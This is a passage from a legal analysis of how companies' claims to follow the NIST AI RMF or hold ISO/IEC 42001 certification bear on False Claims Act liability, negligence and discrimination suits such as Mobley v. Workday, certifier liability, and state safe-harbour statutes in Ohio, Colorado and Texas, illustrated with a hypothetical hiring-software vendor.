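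Outsiders can seldom check a company's claim to follow the AI RMF, but insiders can, and the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (Justice Department, 2026) reports that Rachel Tenney, a former Honeywell employee, received $375,823. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million. In both cases, as in Illumina's, the whistleblower's share was between 18% and 20%.

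### What AI purchasing rules ask for

A company that sells AI to the federal government in late 2026 may have to document a good deal, but the NIST AI RMF has become less prominent in the main purchasing rule through successive revisions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy from, published a first draft in March. That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply, on request, existing documents sufficient to show compliance, including system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines".

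The same draft would have required contractors to disclose whether they had modified or configured a system to comply with a foreign government's framework or a commercial one. ISO/IEC 42001 is arguably a commercial framework, so a vendor might have had to report its compliance work as a possible problem. A vendor could answer that the standard governs its organisation and that complying with it had not changed the system.

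GSA narrowed the clause in June to large language models that process government data. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says that draft sorted suppliers into four roles, such as developer and integrator, with definitions aligned with the AI RMF. The final version took effect on 19 October, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that it drops those definitions. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) does not mention the AI RMF among the final terms. Neither account suggests that a vendor needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

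The final clause still requires contractors to make many statements that could turn out to be false. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias in the output. It must also show that it complies, partly through attestations from its subcontractors. A contractor that concealed a change of this kind while continuing to send invoices would be in a similar position to the clinic in *Escobar*.

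In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, objected that the June draft required contractors to certify how a model had been configured, which the model's developer typically does not tell them. It asked GSA to protect contractors whose developers refuse to cooperate. The knowledge requirement already gives some protection, since a contractor that asked, got no answer and said so has not lied. But a contractor that guessed to complete the form could be reckless.

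State rules tend to reach vendors indirectly. A 2025 Texas law requires the state's information-technology department to write a code of ethics for public bodies that buy or use AI, with guidance that aligns with the AI RMF. The duty falls on the public bodies, but officials who have to follow the framework have a reason to ask suppliers about it. About thirty states have their own false claims acts, under which a false answer could create liability.

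No reported False Claims Act case appears to concern the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. This is weak evidence that none exists, because whistleblower suits begin under seal, and almost 23 months passed between Lenore's complaint and the settlement. More False Claims Act suits of all kinds are coming. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for possible cases. Such searches might expose a supplier whose certificate has lapsed, but a false claim to follow the AI RMF will usually come to light only if an insider reports it.

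### Tarnbrook fills in a questionnaire

Suppose a federal agency wants software to rank job applicants. In a questionnaire, the agency asks which AI risk framework the vendor follows and whether the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Tarnbrook's sales team pastes in statement B, "We follow the NIST AI RMF", and statement C, "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001". The agency makes the answers part of the contract and pays $100,000 every three months for three years.

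Whether statement B is false depends partly on what the form asks. If it asks vendors to confirm that they have evaluated their software for bias, as the framework recommends, the answer is false, because Tarnbrook has not. If it asks only for the name of a framework, Tarnbrook can argue for SolarWinds' loose reading of "follows". After *SuperValu*, that argument works only if Tarnbrook believed it at the time. An email in which the head of compliance told the sales team "we can't say this until the bias work is done" would probably defeat it. A salesperson who never asked anyone in compliance may have been reckless.

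The government would still have to prove materiality. Including the question on the form is not enough, since agencies ask vendors many questions whose answers go unread. Proof that the agency had scored the answers, or had rejected another bidder for lacking a framework, would be much stronger evidence. The subject of the question also helps the government, because an employer has good reason to care whether software that ranks applicants has been tested for bias. But if Tarnbrook had shown the agency its assessment, with 32 subcategories unfinished, and the agency had kept paying, the case would very probably fail.

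If the government won and persuaded the court that untested software was worth 25% less, its loss would be $300,000 of the $1.2 million it had paid. Tarnbrook would owe three times that loss, or $900,000, plus at least $171,696 in penalties for the twelve invoices. The employee who wrote "not yet implemented" in the assessment could receive roughly $160,000 to $270,000 for reporting the false claim. Tarnbrook would probably face only an FTC order, with no fine, for making the same claim of conformity on its website.

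Statement C is more dangerous here than in the other settings. If the form asks whether a certificate covers the product on offer, the answer is false, since Tarnbrook's certificate covers only its hosting unit. If it asks whether the company is certified, the answer is a half-truth like the one about the roads, and Tarnbrook knows what it left out. Tarnbrook could best protect itself by attaching the certificate, because an official who could read the scope on the first page and bought the software anyway would be a weak witness for the government.

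## Conformity as evidence of reasonable care

In the cases so far, a conformity claim could only hurt the company that made it. But what the company actually did under a framework can also help it, most obviously when an injured person sues for negligence. That person must show that the company owed them reasonable care, meaning the conduct the law expects of a sensible firm in the same position, and that its failure to take that care caused the harm. If many firms in an industry follow a framework, it is an obvious guide for both sides to what a sensible firm does.

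### What an industry's habits prove

In March 1928, two tugs without working radio receivers were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs in the area had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, though some captains brought their own. The owners lost in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) even though they had followed the usual practice of their trade. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

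Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, doing what others do in the same circumstances is evidence that a firm was careful, and departing from that custom in a way that increases risk is evidence that it was negligent. In either case, a jury can still reach the opposite conclusion.

Courts treat published voluntary standards in much the same way, usually by letting an expert explain them to the jury. Breaking a safety statute is more serious, since in many states that alone proves a lack of care. So a company that had implemented every subcategory of the AI RMF could tell a jury about it but could not end the lawsuit by proving it. (Some states have passed statutes that do turn conformity into a defence.)

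### Whether the AI RMF sets the expected level of care

People who think a popular framework becomes a legal expectation reason roughly as follows. Sensible developers follow the AI RMF, which includes a particular precaution. The defendant skipped that precaution and the harm it guards against occurred, so the defendant was probably careless. This argument doesn't require NIST to have regulatory power, but each step must be true.

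Hiring software is a good place to test whether following the framework is customary. Workday (2025), a large seller of human-resources software, announced in June 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an outside assessor's attestation that it was aligned with the AI RMF. Two months later, *Beamery Achieves ISO 42001 Certification* (Saidov, 2025) announced the same certification for a competitor. Dayforce (2026) announced both the certification and the attestation in February 2026.

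Three announcements are weak evidence of a custom, because vendors without a certificate don't announce that they lack one. Workday also stressed that it had undergone the evaluations "proactively and voluntarily", to give customers "unparalleled confidence", which suggests that such evaluations were not common practice. A custom of buying certificates would also be less relevant to an applicant who blames biased software than a custom of testing rankings for bias, which could be common among vendors even if few had consulted the AI RMF.

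After *The T.J. Hooper*, the applicant can show carelessness without proving that the precaution was customary in the industry. In *Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the test as an inequality, under which a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a bias test costs $40,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that the test would catch and that would otherwise cost applicants $2 million. P × L is $200,000, five times the cost of the test, so skipping it is careless even if every competitor skips it too. The AI RMF helps the applicant modestly, because it is hard for a vendor to say that nobody could have thought of testing for bias when a federal agency had published the idea in 2023.

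The framework as a whole is also too general to define a level of care. A jury told that the defendant "did not follow the AI RMF" would not know what the defendant should have done, because NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories. A single subcategory is much more useful. An expert can explain that Measure 2.11 means evaluating fairness and bias and recording the results, and the jury can decide whether the defendant did so. The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 give the expert more detail to draw on, but they concern process.

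The link to the harm is the weakest step in a claim that a vendor skipped Measure 2.11. The injured person still has to show that the bias evaluation would have changed something, and NIST leaves a vendor free to accept the bias it finds. That freedom also weakens conformity as a defence, because if a vendor found bias and released the software anyway, the injured person can use the test results to prove that it knew.

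### Security standards in data-breach suits

Cybersecurity frameworks are older than AI frameworks, so courts have had more time to consider them. Victims of data breaches often cite NIST's publications in their complaints, because a judge may dismiss a complaint whose only basis for alleging poor security is the breach itself. Large breach cases usually settle after that stage, so juries have had little chance to decide whether following NIST's guidance amounts to reasonable care. The more informative decisions concern other rules.

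*Guin v. Brazos* (2006) is about as favorable a ruling as a defendant can hope for. A burglar stole a laptop from the home of an employee of Brazos, a student-loan company, and the laptop may have held unencrypted data about borrowers. Stacy Guin, a borrower, sued for negligence. A federal judge in Minnesota ruled for Brazos without a trial, partly because it had the written security policies, current risk assessments and proper safeguards required by a federal financial privacy law, which did not require encryption. But Brazos was following a statute, and Guin could not show that anyone had misused his data, so the case gives only limited support to a company that followed a voluntary framework and is sued by someone who was actually harmed.

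In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a construction company's account through online transfers, and the bank recovered less than half. Patco sued under commercial law, which shifts such losses to the customer only if the bank's security was "commercially reasonable". The bank had bought a security package designed to meet guidance from federal banking regulators, but it had set the system to ask security questions on nearly every transfer, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. The system also flagged the thefts as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank reviewed them. The appeals court in Boston held that the security was not commercially reasonable.

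An audit covers a company's practices only on certain days, so it may not show whether the company took reasonable care when harm occurred. The chief executive of the retailer Target said that an assessor had certified in September 2013 that the company met the payment-card industry's security standard. Within about three months, hackers had taken data on some 40 million cards. Banks sued Target for the cost of replacing the cards, and in December 2014 a federal judge let their negligence claim proceed because they had plausibly alleged that Target had switched off a security feature and ignored warnings as the attack began. Target later settled.

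### Workday's attestations and the lawsuit against it

The closest real case to Tarnbrook's position is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, though it concerns discrimination rather than negligence. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

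Judge Rita Lin let the central claims against Workday go ahead in July 2024. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she held that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet, who is not the agent of an employer that uses it to sort applicants by birth date. Mobley alleged that Workday's software itself rejected some candidates and recommended others.

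In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Less than four weeks later, Workday announced that Schellman, an audit firm, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001 and that Coalfire, a security firm, had attested to its alignment with the AI RMF. Workday called both "accreditations" in its press release, but the word properly refers to the assessment of a certifier.

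The certificates issued in 2025 have limited value in Mobley's lawsuit against Workday because they are not evidence of how anyone tested the software in earlier years, such as 2021. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, from Mealey's, reports that the group Mobley proposed goes back to 24 September 2020, so almost five years of the disputed applications came before the certificates were announced.

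The scope of Workday's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also matters, because it may not cover two of the three features challenged in the case, and a customer who reads only the press release would not suspect this. Those two features, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Workday's compliance page lists the products the certificate covers, from payroll to contract management, and HiredScore is not among them, although the same page names it under two security audits. The third feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting and may fall under the listed "Human Capital Management" suite. Workday describes the AI RMF attestation as applying to "Workday, Inc.", with no list of products.

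Neither document appears to have played a part in any ruling, and *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) does not mention either among the arguments it describes from Workday's latest filings. The closest dispute concerned an "AI Fact Sheet" in which Workday had told the public that it tests for bias. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the applicants asked for the test data and a magistrate judge refused in May 2026. The judge found that the testing was privileged because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, and that merely mentioning the testing in public did not waive the privilege. Judge Lin left that decision in place in June.

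That ruling makes the programme hard to use in Workday's defence. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* quoted the company as saying "We rigorously test our products as part of our Responsible AI program". Workday has also advertised that the outside evaluations validate its "fairness testing". But if it tells the court that its tests prove the software fair, it will probably have to hand them over, a risk that Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* warns defence lawyers about. Testing done to satisfy an auditor also looks like ordinary business, which would make it harder to keep privileged. Vendors may therefore end up running one set of tests for the certifier and another for their lawyers.

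The case is still far from a verdict. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group's members. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. HR Dive notes a further argument, that the federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, so it could matter on appeal even though the age claim is still in the case.

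### Why a sound process does not answer the claim

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a vendor's software, which passes 400 of the men and 240 of the women to the interview stage. The women's pass rate of 24% is 60% of the men's rate of 40%. A long-standing federal rule of thumb treats anything under 80% as a sign of disparate impact. The employer, or a vendor acting as its agent, can then defend the software by proving that its rankings are related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that the defendant refused to adopt an equally good method with less disparate impact.

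A well-run governance programme is not part of any step in that sequence. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that good intentions do not excuse a hiring requirement that shuts people out for reasons unrelated to the job, and the same reasoning applies to careful paperwork. An auditor who confirms that the vendor has a procedure for bias testing has not measured the 24% or checked whether the rankings predict job performance. A study of later job performance would be a much better defence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

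An employer's process still matters in limited ways. Under federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age, and a 2012 regulation lists as relevant how far the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce it. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant evidence, along with its quality, recency and results and the company's response to them. Workday faces claims under California law too, because Judge Lin ruled in June 2026 that its own conduct at its California headquarters was enough to support them. Even under these rules, an employer benefits from testing and correcting the software, and a claim of conformity with a framework is at best a sign that someone did so.

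### The certifier's own liability

The FTC held TRUSTe responsible for the reviews it skipped, but an injured person needs their own legal claim. Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her kitchen floor and was hurt. *Good Housekeeping* magazine had given the shoes its seal and told readers it made sure the products it advertised were good. She sued its publisher, Hearst, alleging that it had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let her negligence claim go forward. The court reasoned that Hearst owed ordinary care to buyers who relied on the seal because it had lent its reputation to help sell the product and profited from doing so. The court refused to hold Hearst liable without fault, as a manufacturer can be, partly because an endorser should not be responsible for a single badly made pair.

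An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is less directly connected to the harm than Hearst was, because it certifies a management system rather than a product. American courts also allow recovery more readily for physical injury than for purely financial loss. For financial loss, many states limit a negligent certifier's liability to the small group it knew would rely on its work. An employer that bought software after receiving the certificate might belong to that group, but it would have to explain why it had not read the certificate's scope.

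The EU Court of Justice took a similar middle position in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The French company PIP had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had audited PIP's quality system under the EU's medical-device rules, visiting eight times in ten years, always by appointment. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sought €40,000 from TÜV. The court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records. Once it had evidence that the devices might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, while French courts later held TÜV liable to other patients.

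PIP could not sell its implants without that audit, and patients had to trust it. An AI vendor seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification voluntarily, so a court would probably be slower to infer that the audit exists to protect third parties. The duty to follow up warning signs is easier to apply to AI auditors. An auditor that finds a client's bias tests missing and renews the certificate anyway would struggle to argue that it was not at fault.

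### A rejected applicant sues Tarnbrook

Suppose the 1,000 women in the earlier example applied through Tarnbrook's software, and one of the 760 it screened out sues. She had taken two years of maternity leave, and the software marked her down for the gap.

Her negligence claim would probably fail early, regardless of Tarnbrook's record on the AI RMF, because courts rarely hold that a company owes strangers a duty of care when their only harm is lost earnings. If Tarnbrook's software had instead missed a tumour on an X-ray, negligence would be the main claim and the framework evidence would matter. Her discrimination claim is much stronger. If other courts follow Judge Lin, she can sue Tarnbrook directly as the employer's agent and rely on the 24% and 40% figures.

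Statement A, "Our governance is informed by the NIST AI RMF", has no bearing on those numbers. Statement B, "We follow the NIST AI RMF", would hurt Tarnbrook's defence, because if its lawyers mention the framework, the plaintiff's lawyers will ask for the internal assessment and show the jury that Tarnbrook had marked the bias evaluation "not yet implemented". Tarnbrook's compliance staff wrote that assessment in the ordinary course of business, so it would be difficult to withhold as legal advice, the way Workday withheld its tests. In California, the missing evaluation would be relevant evidence in its own right.

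Statement C, "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001", would not help either side much, since the certificate covers the hosting unit, which did not make the decision to reject her. She also has no realistic claim against the certifier, because she never saw the certificate and was not physically hurt, and because the certifier never audited the ranking software.

If the applicant also sues the employer, the employer may try to recover its losses from Tarnbrook. Unlike her, it read statement B before it bought the software. Tarnbrook's cheapest protection against both of them was to finish Measure 2.11, discover the penalty for employment gaps, and remove it if gaps did not predict performance. Removing the penalty would have put more women through to interview.

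## State laws that reward conformity with a legal defence

A jury can give a company's conformity with a framework as much or as little weight as it likes. Some American states have limited that choice with safe harbours, which are laws that remove or reduce a company's liability if it meets a stated condition, such as following a named framework. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018, and Colorado used the same idea in a 2024 law on AI.

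Safe harbour laws can differ greatly. One may defeat a whole lawsuit over a breach, while another rules out only extra damages. Some provide a defence against claims by injured people, and others only against claims by the attorney general. The laws also differ in which frameworks they accept, how closely a company must follow one, who must prove that it did, and how long the company has to catch up when the framework changes.

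### Data breaches came first

Since 2010, Nevada has protected merchants that meet the payment-card industry's security standard, but other states copied Ohio's law. *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a chapter of the Ohio Revised Code, offers a legal defence to almost any business that handles personal information. The business must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the statute's list, which includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its Special Publications 800-171 and 800-53, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Hospitals and banks can qualify by conforming to all of the federal security rules that already apply to them. How elaborate the programme must be depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and what it can afford.

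In return, the business gets an affirmative defence, a ground that defeats liability if the defendant pleads and proves it. Suppose hackers steal card numbers from an Ohio furniture shop and a customer sues for negligence. The shop has the burden of proving that its programme met the statute's conditions, as Shackelford et al. note in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, and it wins if it does so. If NIST revises the framework, the shop has one year from publication to follow the revision.

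Later states changed almost every part of this design.

| Law | Who can use it | What it gives | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Almost any business | A full defence to tort claims (civil wrongs such as negligence) | Comply with a written programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework |
| Utah, 2021 | Any person or business | A full defence to claims under Utah law, including claims over a slow response | "Reasonably" comply with such a programme, or with its own programme if that meets the statute's tests |
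| Connecticut, 2021 | Almost any business | No punitive damages | Conform to a framework and avoid gross negligence |
| Iowa, 2023 | Almost any business | A full defence to tort claims | Meet conditions like Ohio's and spend at least as much on security as its maximum probable loss |
| Texas, 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | No exemplary damages, which are much the same as punitive damages | Conform to a framework, with requirements scaled to its size |

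Under Utah's law, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat and did nothing about it. Ohio's law lacks this sensible exception. Connecticut gives companies only six months to follow a revised framework. Iowa's spending rule looks nearly unusable, since a company that expects a probable loss of up to $5 million would have to spend $5 million on security to qualify.

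Tennessee and Nebraska bar class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Neither law requires the company to follow a framework or have any particular security programme. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls Tennessee's law probably the most protective of companies in the country.

No court appears to have decided a case on Ohio's defence in the eight years since it took effect, or on the similar defences in other states, most likely because defendants rarely reach the point where it would help. A data breach usually affects people in many states, so they can sue elsewhere. Mondaq's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* (2019) adds that they can sue for breach of contract, which the defence does not cover. A company that does face an Ohio negligence claim has to prove facts about its programme, and Mondaq's *Ohio's New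 Cybersecurity Law Creating a Data Breach Safe Harbor* points out that it cannot do this early in a lawsuit. Large breach cases tend to settle soon after the early stages.

Ohio's legislature had expected the law to discourage some suits and help courts dispose of others faster. It may have discouraged some, which would also explain the missing decisions. Or it may offer little protection, as a commentator on LexBlog suggested by comparing it to "a really small umbrella in a downpour". Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) suggests using the law as leverage for an earlier settlement, which would not appear in the law reports.

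If thieves stole the CVs on Tarnbrook's servers, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not help it much under any of these laws. Ohio's list, for example, includes the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security standards but not ISO/IEC 42001.

### Colorado's presumption and Colorado's defence

The Colorado General Assembly passed the Colorado AI Act as *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this to include unlawful impact on a protected group as well as unlawful treatment. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

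The act had two safe harbors, and a company needed quite different evidence for each, though lawyers often speak as if there were only one.

The first was a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court assumes until the other side disproves it. If a developer had complied with the act's section on developers and any rules the attorney general made, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. That section contained specific duties. A developer had to give its customers documents describing how it had evaluated the system for discrimination, publish a summary of how it managed the risk, and report any discrimination it discovered within 90 days. A deployer earned the same presumption by meeting a longer list, with a risk-management programme, impact assessments at least once a year, and notices and appeals for the people affected. (Read literally, the presumption was circular, because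 the duty of reasonable care was in the same section and so was part of what the company had to comply with. A court would presumably have looked only at the specific duties.)

No framework appears among the developer's duties. A deployer's risk-management programme had to be "reasonable considering" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, along with the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. An employer could therefore earn the presumption without claiming to follow the AI RMF, as long as its own programme was not unreasonable by comparison.

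The second device was an affirmative defence, and it was meant for a company that had already broken the law. The company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged, through adversarial testing, or through an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" one of three things:

- the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001;
- another recognised framework at least as strict as the act;
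- any framework that the attorney general designated.

| | Presumption of reasonable care | Affirmative defence |
|---|---|---|
| Which company it suited | One that had performed the act's specific duties | One that broke the act, then found and fixed the violation |
| Role of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | None for developers, a yardstick for deployers | Compliance with both, or with an accepted alternative, was a condition |
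| Who had to prove what | The company proved it had met the duties, and the attorney general could then prove it was careless anyway | The company proved everything |
| Effect if it succeeded | The attorney general had a harder case | The attorney general lost |

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, for instance, uses "safe harbor" for the presumption, which depended on impact assessments. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have earned that presumption, though a reader could easily conclude that it would.

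The defence also required more than most summaries suggest. Its first option joins the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", while the passage on deployers' programmes joins them with "or". Courts generally assume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, so a company that followed only one of the two frameworks would not have met the first option. It would also have had difficulty meeting the second, because "another" framework naturally means one that the first option doesn't name. The "and" may have been a drafting error. The attorney general could have fixed the problem by designating either framework on its own, or by making rules about the defence under the act.

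The act also required a company to be "in compliance", which FTC staff had thought impossible for a framework of this kind. A Colorado court would have had to decide, without guidance from the act, whether a company needed to follow all 72 subcategories or could choose among them. The act also required the latest version and gave companies no time to adjust, whereas an Ohio business has a year to follow a revision. A Colorado company that had followed version 1.0 faithfully could have lost its defence on the day NIST published version 2.

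Neither device would have helped a defendant in a private lawsuit, because both applied only to cases that the attorney general brought. The act did not let individuals sue under it, but it left their existing rights unchanged, so a rejected applicant could still have brought a claim under discrimination law.

### How the Colorado act ended

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Industry objected to its cost, and the governor, Jared Polis, had asked for changes when he signed it. One set of proposed amendments published by the Colorado General Assembly would have replaced the developer's rebuttable presumption with a rule that a compliant developer "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general could no longer have proved otherwise. In a special session in August 2025, legislators agreed only to postpone the act until 30 June 2026.

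xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, then sued in federal court to stop the act on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The state did not put up much of a fight. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement. The court agreed, and ordered the attorney general not to start enforcement over any violation that occurred up to 14 days after it ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement that the legislature passed in that session. It did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

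On 14 May 2026 Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repealed the act and replaced it with a much narrower one. The old law had not yet taken effect, so no company had pleaded its defence and no court had interpreted the "and".

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless the litigation delays it. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and relies on disclosure. Developers must document a tool's uses and known limitations. Deployers must notify people, explain adverse outcomes, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The act drops the earlier duty of reasonable care, along with the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, so a presumption of reasonable care would serve no purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine and Arnold & Porter both compare the two acts closely, and neither describes any defence in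 the new act for following a framework.

The new act instead gives companies a chance to fix violations. The attorney general must usually allow 60 days for this before suing, though not if the violation was knowing or repeated. This right to cure expires in 2030. After that, or where the right does not apply, a violation can cost up to $20,000.

### What the Texas act protects

Texas is the state where a conformity claim could matter today. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main rules are in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's Business and Commerce Code. The chapter forbids a short list of uses, such as building a system to encourage suicide. For private companies that sell hiring software, the important rule forbids developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group.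 A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can sue.

The act's safe harbour is a single badly written sentence. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of four things. The first three are feedback, testing, and following guidelines from state agencies. The fourth reads in full:

"if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework, "an internal review process."

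Two law firms read this differently. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a separate ground, so a company that follows the profile cannot be liable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats all four items as ways of discovering a violation, and the framework as a condition on the last.

The second reading is almost certainly right. The four items all complete the phrase "discovers a violation of this chapter through", and the fourth makes sense only if its object is "an internal review process". With the condition moved to the end, the fourth item says that the defendant discovers a violation through an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the profile. On DLA Piper's reading, the words "an internal review process" have no grammatical function, and DLA Piper quotes them without explaining them. The Colorado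 act, passed a year earlier, has a very similar list, in which feedback, adversarial testing and internal review are also ways of discovering a violation.

The best argument for the other reading is about purpose. The legislature went to the trouble of naming NIST's profile, and it seems a small reward if a company that follows the profile gets protection only when it has broken the law and found out by one particular route. But the act already protects companies generously. It requires proof of intent, and it presumes that everybody used reasonable care, whether or not they have read a word of NIST. (That presumption is itself puzzling, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.)

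A Texas company therefore gets less from following the profile than the statute's mention of the framework suggests. If it finds the violation through testing or a customer complaint, it does not need the framework. If it follows the profile but misses a violation that the attorney general then finds, it has no safe harbour. The framework matters only when the company finds the violation in some other way.

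Colorado's defence was for a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the Texas safe harbour requires only that the company "discovers" it. A separate section gives every accused company 60 days to cure after the attorney general writes to it, and bars a lawsuit if the company does so and shows how. The cases that reach court will therefore involve violations that the company could not or did not cure. Read literally, the safe harbour would then protect a company that discovered its own discrimination and left it alone. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by holding that knowingly continuing a violation is a new violation. The attorney general would have reason to argue this, because the act's penalties are $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

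A safe harbour for discovering one's own intentional discrimination makes sense for a company in which one employee discriminated and the others found out later. Otherwise it is strange, because people usually already know what they intend.

### Vetoes, amendments and private auditors

Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that resembled Colorado's act but gave more weight to the frameworks. A high-risk system that conformed to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent would have been presumed to meet the bill's corresponding requirements. European law creates a similar presumption for harmonised standards. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill that March, saying it would burden the industry.

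Utah's 2025 amendments give companies narrow legal protections. One protects a business from enforcement over the state's disclosure rules if its chatbot tells people clearly, at the start and throughout, that it is AI. Another gives the supplier of a mental-health chatbot a defence if it writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. Neither depends on NIST or ISO, although Arnold & Porter describe the amendments as a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks. Both have the advantage that an official can check whether the company did what the law describes.

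Under Connecticut's 2026 act on AI in employment, an employer cannot defend a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court may count the employer's anti-bias testing in mitigation. The credit is for the testing itself and does not depend on following a particular framework.

In California, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies define good practice. The attorney general would have licensed independent organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have removed the uncertainty about what compliance means, since a developer would either hold a certificate or not. But developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, and a certifier known for strictness might have attracted few clients. The bill relied on the attorney general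 to withdraw the licences of lax certifiers. TRUSTe's skipped reviews continued for about seven years, which suggests that a regulator may take some time to notice such failures. California did not pass the bill that year.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would reward publication instead of conformity. A developer would be immune from certain civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use its product in their work, provided it publishes documents describing the model and how it is meant to behave. Reckless developers would not be immune. A doctor could use the documents to decide whether to trust the system, but a patient whose claim might be barred would probably never see them.

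*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a policy closer to Colorado's affirmative defence. Companies that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it could receive lower penalties or immunity, except in serious or bad-faith cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a similar policy since the 1990s. It waives much of the penalty for polluters that report themselves but generally still collects the money they saved by breaking the rules. The Texas act does not require disclosure to anyone, so the state may never learn of a violation that a company found.

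### Whether the bargain is a good one

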